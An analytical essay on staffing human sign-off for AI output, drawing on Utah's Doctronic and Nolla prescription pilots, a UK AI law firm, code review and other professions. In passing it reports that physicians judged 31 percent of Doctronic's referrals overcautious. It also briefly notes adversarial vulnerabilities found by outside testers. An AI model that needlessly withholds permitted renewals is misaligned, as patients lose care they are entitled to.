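Engineering boards expect engineers to control the work they do with AI, but they don't say how many of the AI's designs an engineer must examine. Utah has set such numbers for prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced that software from Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a program that let AI legally take part in such decisions. A 2024 law allows Utah's AI policy office to temporarily suspend particular rules for a company in return for safeguards and data.

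The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It is allowed to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

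A case goes to a physician if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the patient's medical situation is complicated, or the patient asks. Each renewal is labeled as coming from an AI system, so pharmacists can also refer it to a physician.

### The first 250 patients

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on reporting by Politico, stated that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system would act alone. The signed contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has a smaller quota and a longer period of review:

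| Phase | Patients covered | When physicians review | Share of AI renewals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | 100% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | 100% |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, in a monthly sample | 5–10% |

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so a quota of 250 for each class would have required at least 2,250 reviews. The 250 patients are instead spread over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug.

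In April 2026 state officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the first phase can end, so reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. In October 2026, nine months after the announcement, physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

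The second phase would not save physicians any time either, because they would review just as many renewals, only later. Patients would get their medicine sooner, but a physician might not catch a mistake until after the patient had started taking the pills.

### What the reviewing physicians found

The state has published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69 percent of the referrals appropriate and 31 percent too cautious.

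So out of every 100 requests, the software recommended about 6.5 renewals that a physician would have held back, and referred about 9 that it could have renewed. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports 97 percent agreement after a secondary review, which would reduce the 6.5 to about 2.

This is weak evidence for removing the physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the review, although the state has started an independent one. The physicians also judged each case from the information the software had gathered. They could ask for more but might not notice that the patient had left something out.

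About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The results suggest that the exception rate will affect staffing more than the sampling rate. If the software keeps referring 28 of every 100 requests in the third phase, and physicians sample 5 to 10 percent of the other 72, they will review 32 to 35 of every 100, including only 4 to 7 from sampling. Without the referrals that physicians found too cautious, the total would fall to between 23 and 27. Referred cases are also likely to take longer to review than sampled ones, since the software refers the complicated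 cases.

Doctronic has a commercial reason to reach the third phase. It charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's. At an illustrative rate of $120 an hour for a physician's time, a two-minute review would cost the entire fee.

### A prescriber's name without a prescriber's review

In the first phase of the agreement, the accountable signer is a Utah-licensed physician who approves each prescription renewal. Later renewals may still carry the name of a prescriber who has not looked at the case. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorized, as long as the clinician does not deal directly with the patient. In engineering, lending a name in this way is called plan stamping.

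The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and people harmed by the system can still pursue any legal remedy. Becker's reported that the company had bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying $4 a month, the limit would have been $200.

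In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and recommended suspending the program immediately. State officials refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without that review.

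The May memorandum contains a better argument for the later phases. When an ordinary clinic renews a long-term prescription, a covering clinician often approves it from a queue with little individual review, although the office concedes that precise national data are limited. If that is the usual standard, software that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. The office also acknowledges that missing laboratory results and other records matter most in long-term illness.

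For some riskier drugs, the office proposed contact with a physician on a fixed schedule. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year afterwards. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would have to see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that. These visits and reviews would take physician time for each patient, however low the sampling rate fell. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

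### Two physicians per prescription, then one in ten

Utah's later agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes creams and other topical drugs for acne, includes pass marks, which the Doctronic agreement does not. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians review every prescription in the first phase before the pharmacist receives it. In the second phase, physicians review every prescription afterwards, and in the last phase they review a sample of at least 10 percent.

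To move to the next phase, Nolla's software must agree with the physicians in at least 95 percent of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a case in which the patient does not qualify for the drug. Doctronic's agreement rate would meet the 95 percent threshold after secondary review (97 percent) but not before it (91 percent), so a state using such a threshold would have to specify which figure counts.

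Nolla starts with the strictest review of any arrangement here, even though its drugs seem less dangerous than Doctronic's, which include blood thinners. This may be because Nolla's software writes first prescriptions, while Doctronic's only continues treatments that a clinician has already chosen. The state announced the Nolla pilot on October 5, 2026, so there are no results to compare yet.

The agreement does not shield Nolla or its clinicians from lawsuits. Each prescription lists the overseeing prescriber's national provider number, so a pharmacist or regulator can trace it to a person.

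### Start-up quotas and samples

A start-up quota requires a fixed number of human reviews, so the share of work reviewed shrinks as volume grows. A quota of 250 reviews covers 2.5 percent of 10,000 renewals but 0.025 percent of a million. The table adds Utah's two later phases, assuming that each patient renews one prescription once. It leaves out the cases that the software refers to a physician.

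| Renewals issued by AI | 250 reviews | 1,250 reviews | 1,250 reviews, then a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 6.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.125% | 5.1% |

At five minutes each, 250 reviews take about 21 hours of a physician's time, whether the system later issues ten thousand renewals or a million. A quota by itself therefore creates almost no lasting work for signers, while the 5 percent sample does because it grows with volume.

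A small quota is also a weak test for rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 250 reviews would have a 78 percent chance of including none, and 1,250 reviews would have a 29 percent chance. A million renewals would include about 1,000 dangerous ones. Utah's quota is 250 reviews before the software may act with review only afterward. That is half the 500 trial checks that Wisconsin requires of a single pharmacy technician, even though the software could serve the whole state.

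The quota also covers only the version of the software in use at the time. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Continued sampling would help detect such a change, and regulators could restart the quota after every major update.

The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on the number of items sampled. Five percent of 1,000 renewals is 50, too few to measure a low error rate, while 5 percent of a million is 50,000, more than a regulator needs, so a high-volume company could reasonably argue for a lower percentage. But sampling protects few patients. At the initial 91 percent agreement rate, 10,000 requests would include about 650 renewals that a physician would have held back, and a 10 percent sample would catch about 65 of them.

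### Garfield: solicitors who plan to sample

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield in 2025 as a law firm that provides its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover small unpaid debts by drafting letters and court documents. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, as they would be for a junior colleague's drafts. The founders have said they would check every output at first and move to sampling later.

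The client must also approve each step the system takes. This helps catch factual errors, because a business knows whether a customer owes it £800 or £8,000, but it is a poor check on the law, which is the part the client is paying for. The regulator addressed one legal risk by barring the system from proposing case law, which language models sometimes invent.

A solicitor who spent three minutes on each letter could check 32,000 in a 1,600-hour year. By checking only a 5 percent sample, the same solicitor could answer for 640,000. Garfield's solicitors would answer to their regulator for the 95 percent they had not read, so they would have a personal reason to be careful about how low the sampling rate goes. In Utah's third phase, by contrast, the licensing division has promised not to discipline physicians merely for being named.

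### Code review

Software developers have no license to lose, and their employers usually bear the cost of faulty code. But they keep better records of their reviews than most professions do. A developer proposes a change as a "pull request", and the system that stores the code normally logs who approved it, when they did so, and whether someone later reversed ("reverted") it.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues studied 802 developers and found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The rates at which developers merged changes into the shared code or later reverted them stayed flat, so about twice as many changes entered the code. If the same people review all the changes in the same total time, each change gets 48 percent of the time it had before.

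A team can avoid this by adding reviewers or by letting an automated reviewer approve some changes. Automated approval lowers the share of review done by people, as when AI replaces the second reader of a mammogram. Calculating each person's review load therefore requires counting the human approvals in the log, not just the pull requests.

The flat revert rate is mildly reassuring, since hurried approval of bad code should eventually raise it. But the number of reverts still roughly doubled along with the number of changes. Reverts also don't capture every error, because developers often fix a fault with a further change, and some faults, such as security holes, can go unnoticed for years.

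## What the cases imply for the number of signers per unit of AI output

Code reviewers and Utah's physicians are accountable for output that software produces faster than people can read it, and nobody has settled how much of it one person should cover. There are some numbers from the older professions for comparison, but most of the measured ratios in this table come from a single country, trial or laboratory.

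| Signer | Unit | Legal cap | Measured ratio | What sets the limit | Gain once a tool arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with physician assistants (PAs), California | PAs at one time | 8 | No average available | Law, for a few employers; otherwise charts to review and calls for advice | No tool; a new law doubled the cap |
| Pharmacists, California | Technicians per pharmacist | 3 | No average available | Minutes per prescription | No tool; a new law raised the cap |
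| Anesthesiologists | Operations at once | 4, for Medicare's medical-direction payment | 3 or fewer in 88% of the operations Burns and colleagues compared | Simultaneous demands | None measured |
| Cytologists | Slides a day | 100, weighted by type of review | 94.7 cases in Dallas with AI | Minutes per slide and other duties | 27% more cases per cytologist |
| Radiologists, breast screening | Readings | None, but many programs require two readers | About 5,200 a year in Norway | The number of readers required | 44% fewer readings per woman in the MASAI trial |
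| Audit partners | Hours per audit | None | 212 partner hours in South Korea | Knowledge of the client and the year-end rush | None measured |
| Engineers | Projects or plans sealed | None | 5 to 10 projects a week, by one architect's account | Knowledge of the work | None measured |
| Physicians in Utah's Doctronic pilot | Renewals | None, but a required review share | All renewals reviewed as of October 2026 | The agreement with the state | None yet |
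| Code reviewers | Changes to code | None | No average available | Employers' rules and minutes per change | 2.09 times as many changes proposed |

Only cytology has a legal cap, a measured ratio and a measured gain from a tool. That gain is 27 percent, and the table contains no evidence that a tool lets a signer who still looks at every item do the work of ten signers.

The table doesn't support a single ratio for AI output, because the limits have different causes. Which limit applies depends on whether the output can wait and how much the signer must know about each item.

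### Faster reviews, higher caps and skipped checks

Output per signer can rise because a tool shortens the review, lawmakers raise a cap, or people stop checking some items. Only the tool reduces the time the same check takes.

Cytologists in Dallas still looked at every case, so the gain came mainly from a tool, although the rule for full reviews was also looser.

California doubled its limit on PAs per physician without relying on a new tool, and New York's proposal to raise its daily slide limit doesn't rely on one either. Such changes permit more output per signer but do not shorten a review, so a physician who reads every chart can cover no more PAs than before. Tighter regulation reduces output per signer. In South Korea, it and the pandemic together cut an audit partner's capacity from 9.3 audits a year to 6.5.

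The largest reductions in work came from dropping a human check. Mammogram readings fell by 33.5 percent in Denmark and 44 percent in MASAI, where most women had one reader instead of two. They fell by 63.6 percent in the Spanish trial, where software alone cleared the low-risk examinations.

Halving the review time per item and halving the share of items reviewed have the same effect in the staffing formula, but they affect errors differently. Suppose that 10,000 of a million items contain a serious error and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the items they read. If a tool halves the review time and reviewers catch as many errors as before, 2,000 get through. If reviewers instead read a random half of the items at the old speed, 6,000 get through.

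Good selection removes most of that difference. In the Norwegian study of a million past mammograms, the 70 percent of examinations with the lowest risk scores contained only 1.8 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If software sorted the million items equally well and signers read only the riskiest 300,000, about 2,140 errors would get through, compared with 7,600 if they read a random 300,000. At 4.8 minutes per item, 15 signers would be enough in either case.

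This comparison favors the software, because it leaves out the cancers that radiologists had missed. Norway could test the sorting only because it had a million examinations, each already read by two people. A company that starts issuing AI-drafted contracts has no similar archive to test against.

### Signers for a million AI outputs

The next table applies the formula to a million AI outputs a year, with 96,000 working minutes per signer. The 1.2-minute review is close to the 70 seconds per case that researchers timed for the Dallas laboratory's AI system. The cytology cap implies 4.8 minutes, and Norwegian centers allow a radiologist 60 minutes to assess each woman recalled. The 15-minute figure is illustrative.

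| Minutes per review | Signers if they review everything | 10 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 4.8 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 156 | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 625 | 62.5 | 6.25 |

The results range from 625 signers to one-eighth of a signer. Review time changes the result by a factor of 50 and the share of output reviewed by a factor of 100, so a sign-off rule that fixes neither barely limits the number of jobs. In practice, firms would have to round up the smallest figures, because they need a licensed person available even for an hour's work a day, and a substitute during holidays.

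A sampling rate also understates the work if the software refers difficult cases to a person. At the 28 percent referral rate of Utah's pilot, a million requests would produce 280,000 referrals, which would occupy 14 signers at 4.8 minutes each. Reviewing a 10 percent sample of the other 720,000, at 1.2 minutes each, would take less than one more. The work would need fifteen signers in total, but an employer who planned only for 10 percent review would hire one or two.

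### Stopwatch figures and a working laboratory

The formula also assumes that signers can spend all their working minutes on review. The two Dallas studies can be used to test this. Murphy and colleagues timed 70.1 seconds per case in the simulation, which implies about 12 full-time people for a million cases a year. Weatherhead and colleagues found that each screener handled 94.7 cases a day in practice, or about 20,800 over 220 working days. At that rate, a million cases need 48 screeners, four times as many. With the 200-day year used to calculate the 96,000 minutes, the number is 53.

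Screeners using the older imager also worked more slowly in practice than in timed reviews, but the gap was smaller. At the 74.5 cases a day they reviewed in practice, a million cases a year would take 61 screeners working 220 days each, while the timed reviews of 138 seconds per case implied 24.

Paid minutes per case explain the difference. If each cytologist worked an eight-hour day, a case took 6.4 minutes of paid time before the change and 5.1 minutes after it. That saving of about 1.4 minutes is at least as large as the 1.1 minutes of review time the simulation had predicted. Murphy and colleagues found that the time staff spent moving glass slides fell from about 5.3 hours a day to 1.1, which may explain the extra saving if cytologists did some of the carrying. In both periods, about four minutes per case went on work other than review.

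A planner would therefore do better to subtract the minutes a tool saves from the paid time each item takes now than to divide the working year by the new review time. In Dallas, even if review took no time, each case would still take about four minutes of paid time, which would require 42 of the 53 screeners. The four minutes are a rough estimate from one laboratory, whose records give days worked but not hours. A company could reduce them by hiring people who only review. The newer cytologists who only screened Pap tests averaged 87 to 123 cases a day with the new system. At the fastest one's pace, a million cases would still need about 41 people working 200 days a year.

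The tool also increased pathologist reviews from 11.7 to 17.0 per 100 cases. A laboratory that counted only its cytologists would miss this increase. In a profession where experts are scarcer than other staff, the share of work that reaches the experts can matter more than how fast everyone else works.

### One expert behind many workers

Economists have a standard model of that situation. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained why organizations have a few experts support many less knowledgeable workers. Because it is hard to know in advance who can solve a given problem, workers learn to deal with the common ones and pass the exceptional ones to the experts.

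Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI agents to this model. In their version every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a worker with knowledge *z* solves every problem easier than *z*. The worker passes up the rest, a share of 1 − *z*. Each question takes a fraction *h* of the time that a worker spends on one problem, and it takes that long whether or not the expert knows the answer. An expert with *n* workers is fully busy when *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1. The span, meaning the number of workers one expert can support, is therefore:

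span = 1 ÷ (time per question × share of problems passed up)

Suppose a worker spends an hour on each item and an expert takes six minutes, or 0.1 of an hour, to answer a question. If workers refer 20 percent of the items to the expert, one expert can support 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. At 10 percent the expert can support 100 workers, and at 1 percent, 1,000.

The number of workers per signer is a misleading measure when the workers are software. Suppose an AI agent finishes an item in 12 minutes, where a person takes an hour, and each question still takes the expert six minutes. If 20 percent of items raise a question, the expert's span falls from 50 people to 10 agents, but both groups produce 50 items an hour. Items per signer is therefore a steadier measure for AI than agents per signer.

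Experts gain less if answering a question takes almost as long as doing the work. *The Turing Valley* (2024) examines the case where the two take equally long. The expert then handles no more problems than they would alone, and the hierarchy only changes which problems they handle. Designing a hospital may come close to this, because an engineer who has to understand the whole project saves little time by starting from someone else's drawing.

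### What happens when the signer reads everything

The model depends on workers knowing when they need help. A worker who can't solve a problem asks for help, and if nobody can solve it, the firm produces nothing. AI can produce a wrong answer that looks right, and it may not refer the case to anyone. This is the main reason to require a person to read every item, but that requirement limits how far the span can grow as the software improves.

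The next table assumes that each exception takes the signer six minutes. The last two columns add 1.2 minutes of reading time for each item, including the exceptions. The arithmetic is the same as in the cytology rule.

| Share passed up | Items a day, exceptions only | Signers per million, exceptions only | Items a day, reading everything | Signers per million, reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
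| 20% | 400 | 12.5 | 200 | 25 |
| 10% | 800 | 6.3 | 267 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 3.1 | 320 | 15.6 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 0.6 | 381 | 13.1 |
| 0% | No limit | 0 | 400 | 12.5 |

If the exception rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the number of signers needed falls by 90 percent when they see only exceptions, but by only 30 percent when they read everything. As long as signers must read everything and reading takes the same time, better software cannot reduce the number below 12.5.

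Reading everything well may also become harder. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites Bastani and Cachon (2025), who showed that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. A signer who finds one mistake in 1,000 items has little reason to expect one in the next item.

Xu and colleagues add compulsory checking to Garicano's model, and in their main case workers rather than experts do the checking. In one numerical example, checking an AI output takes 40 percent as long as doing the task by hand, and redoing a wrong one takes 80 percent as long. If AI does half of the tasks and gets 10 percent of them wrong, the firm still needs 74 percent of the worker time it needed before. They also assume that people can check only what they know how to do, so checkers must know more as the AI improves.

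Their main result is that the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. With the costs from the same illustration and an assumed error rate of 10 percent, there are 3.4 workers per expert without AI, about 3.25 when AI does 40 percent of the tasks, and 5.8 when it does 80 percent. At 80 percent, the firm needs about two-thirds fewer experts because its workers have learned enough to answer most questions themselves. A sign-off rule could prevent much of that reduction, since a worker who knows as much as the expert but has no license still can't sign.

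### Jobs when tools replace the staff but not the signer

In the audit example, tools halved staff hours on a thousand average Korean audits but left partners' hours unchanged. The next table extends the example to larger cuts and adds the number of audits that would restore the original 1,340 jobs.

| Staff hours removed | Partners | Other staff | Total | Audits needed to restore 1,340 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
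| None | 132 | 1,208 | 1,340 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 132 | 604 | 736 | 1,820 |
| 90% | 132 | 121 | 253 | 5,290 |
| 100% | 132 | 0 | 132 | 10,110 |

Requiring a partner's signature on an audit protects about one job in ten, because partners work about a tenth of the hours. In breast screening, the signers do nearly all the reading themselves, so a rule requiring two readers protects nearly all the reading jobs while it is in force.

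Lower prices seem unlikely to increase demand for audits enough to save audit jobs. Most of that demand comes from companies that must have an audit, and their number won't rise by 82 percent just because audits become cheaper. Demand could grow much more for letters to recover small debts or for patent applications, which jumped in Japan when AI-assisted drafting spread.

Growth would also strain the supply of signers. If audits rose by 82 percent after tools had halved staff hours, the thousand audits would become 1,820, with 241 partners and about 1,100 other staff. The profession would have to find 109 more partners from a pool of juniors and seniors that had shrunk by 109.

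Early evidence from the wider labor market fits this pattern. Xu and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers fell by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI after 2022, while senior employment in those occupations held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters, mostly by hiring less. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. None of these figures isolates licensed professions, so they can't show that signatures protect senior staff. Employers may keep experienced people because AI does not yet do their work.

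### Whether human ratios apply to AI

PAs, nurse anesthetists and cytologists can lose their licenses, which gives them a reason to admit doubt and call the signer in time. A physician can accept responsibility for eight PAs partly because each PA is also accountable. An AI system is not accountable for its work, so we can't infer from that ratio how many AI systems a physician could sign for.

This objection is convincing for headcounts and for work where the signer waits for a call. It matters less for ratios based on how long a person needs to examine an item, such as a cytology slide. Some human assistants, including many junior auditors and the technicians who lay out roof trusses, also have no license to lose. A company's liability can replace part of that personal risk, as in Utah, where the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating its system. A company that pays for mistakes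 will try to reduce them. But the risk of losing a job can't make its software stop at a doubtful renewal, so the company has to build in the conditions for stopping.

AI errors may also be less independent than human ones. Ide and Talamàs note that general-purpose models let many firms share a few systems, and a fault in a shared system recurs wherever firms use it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities in the Doctronic pilot when someone deliberately tries to mislead the system, but it judged that existing safeguards make harm to ordinary patients unlikely. Still, a trick that works once on the software may work for everyone who learns it, while the same trick would not fool every one of a hundred clinicians.

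Repetition makes some errors easier to find. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a million outputs contain about 1,000 errors, whether they come from one AI system or a hundred careless employees. A random 1 percent sample would include about ten of them. If one fault in the system caused all ten, a single correction would prevent the rest, while the employees' mistakes would each have a separate cause. A small sample can therefore do more for AI output than for human work, provided the reviewer can recognize the error. Sampling would not have helped with the Minnesota solar plans if the reviewer had only the same photographs. Shared errors also do more damage before anyone finds them, which is an argument for heavy review at the start.

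Perhaps another AI system could do most of the checking. The pressure to try this is strong. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification limits growth. An MIT Sloan article about their research notes that people can't realistically review all the code AI systems now write, and that the code often ships anyway.

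In Ide and Talamàs's model, a firm never uses AI as both worker and expert, because the AI expert could solve only the problems that the AI worker had already solved. That result depends on the assumptions that every AI system has the same knowledge and that knowledge lies on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* drops the single-scale assumption, so a person and a machine can each know things the other doesn't. Two different AI systems might complement each other in the same way, and a checker that has better records or runs tests on code can catch mistakes that the first system could not.

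A second system helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 10,000 of a million outputs are wrong, and a checking system flags 80 percent of those along with 2 percent of the correct ones. People then have 27,800 flagged items to review. At 4.8 minutes each, that takes 1.4 signers instead of 50, and 2,000 errors remain. If the checker misses many of the same errors as the first system and flags only 20 percent of them, 8,000 remain, but reviewing the flagged items takes only 1.1 signers, so the worse checker would look slightly cheaper. An employer could detect the missed errors only by having people review a random sample of the items that neither system had flagged.

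The last objection is that caps would be poor guides for AI because they come from bargaining between interest groups as well as from concern for safety. The choice of cap affects how many signers are needed. The American Society of Cytopathology proposed a limit of 70 slides a day for machine-assisted screening. In CAP Today's worked example, a cytologist reaches that limit with 100 actual slides, of which 80 get a quick look and 20 also need a full review. The federal formula allows 143. A million slides a year would need 50 cytologists under the society's limit and 35 under the federal one.

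Those 15 jobs gave the profession an interest in the lower number, though the society proposed the 70 only as a maximum average for a laboratory, so faster individuals could have exceeded it. Professional groups do not always ask for stricter rules. In a comment on behalf of cytotechnologists, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and asked regulators to leave room for new technology.

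Both sides can have a financial interest. The board complained that AI or other financial motives had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. But physicians also earn money from appointments to renew prescriptions.

Where a limit came from matters less than whether anyone has tested it since, as the CDC did for the cytology cap and Burns and colleagues did for anesthesia ratios. Nobody seems to have done anything similar for California's limit of eight PAs per physician. A legislature setting a ratio for AI output would have more reason to rely on the tested numbers, but the 4.8 minutes is the time needed to examine a slide, and a tax return or a contract would need its own timing study.
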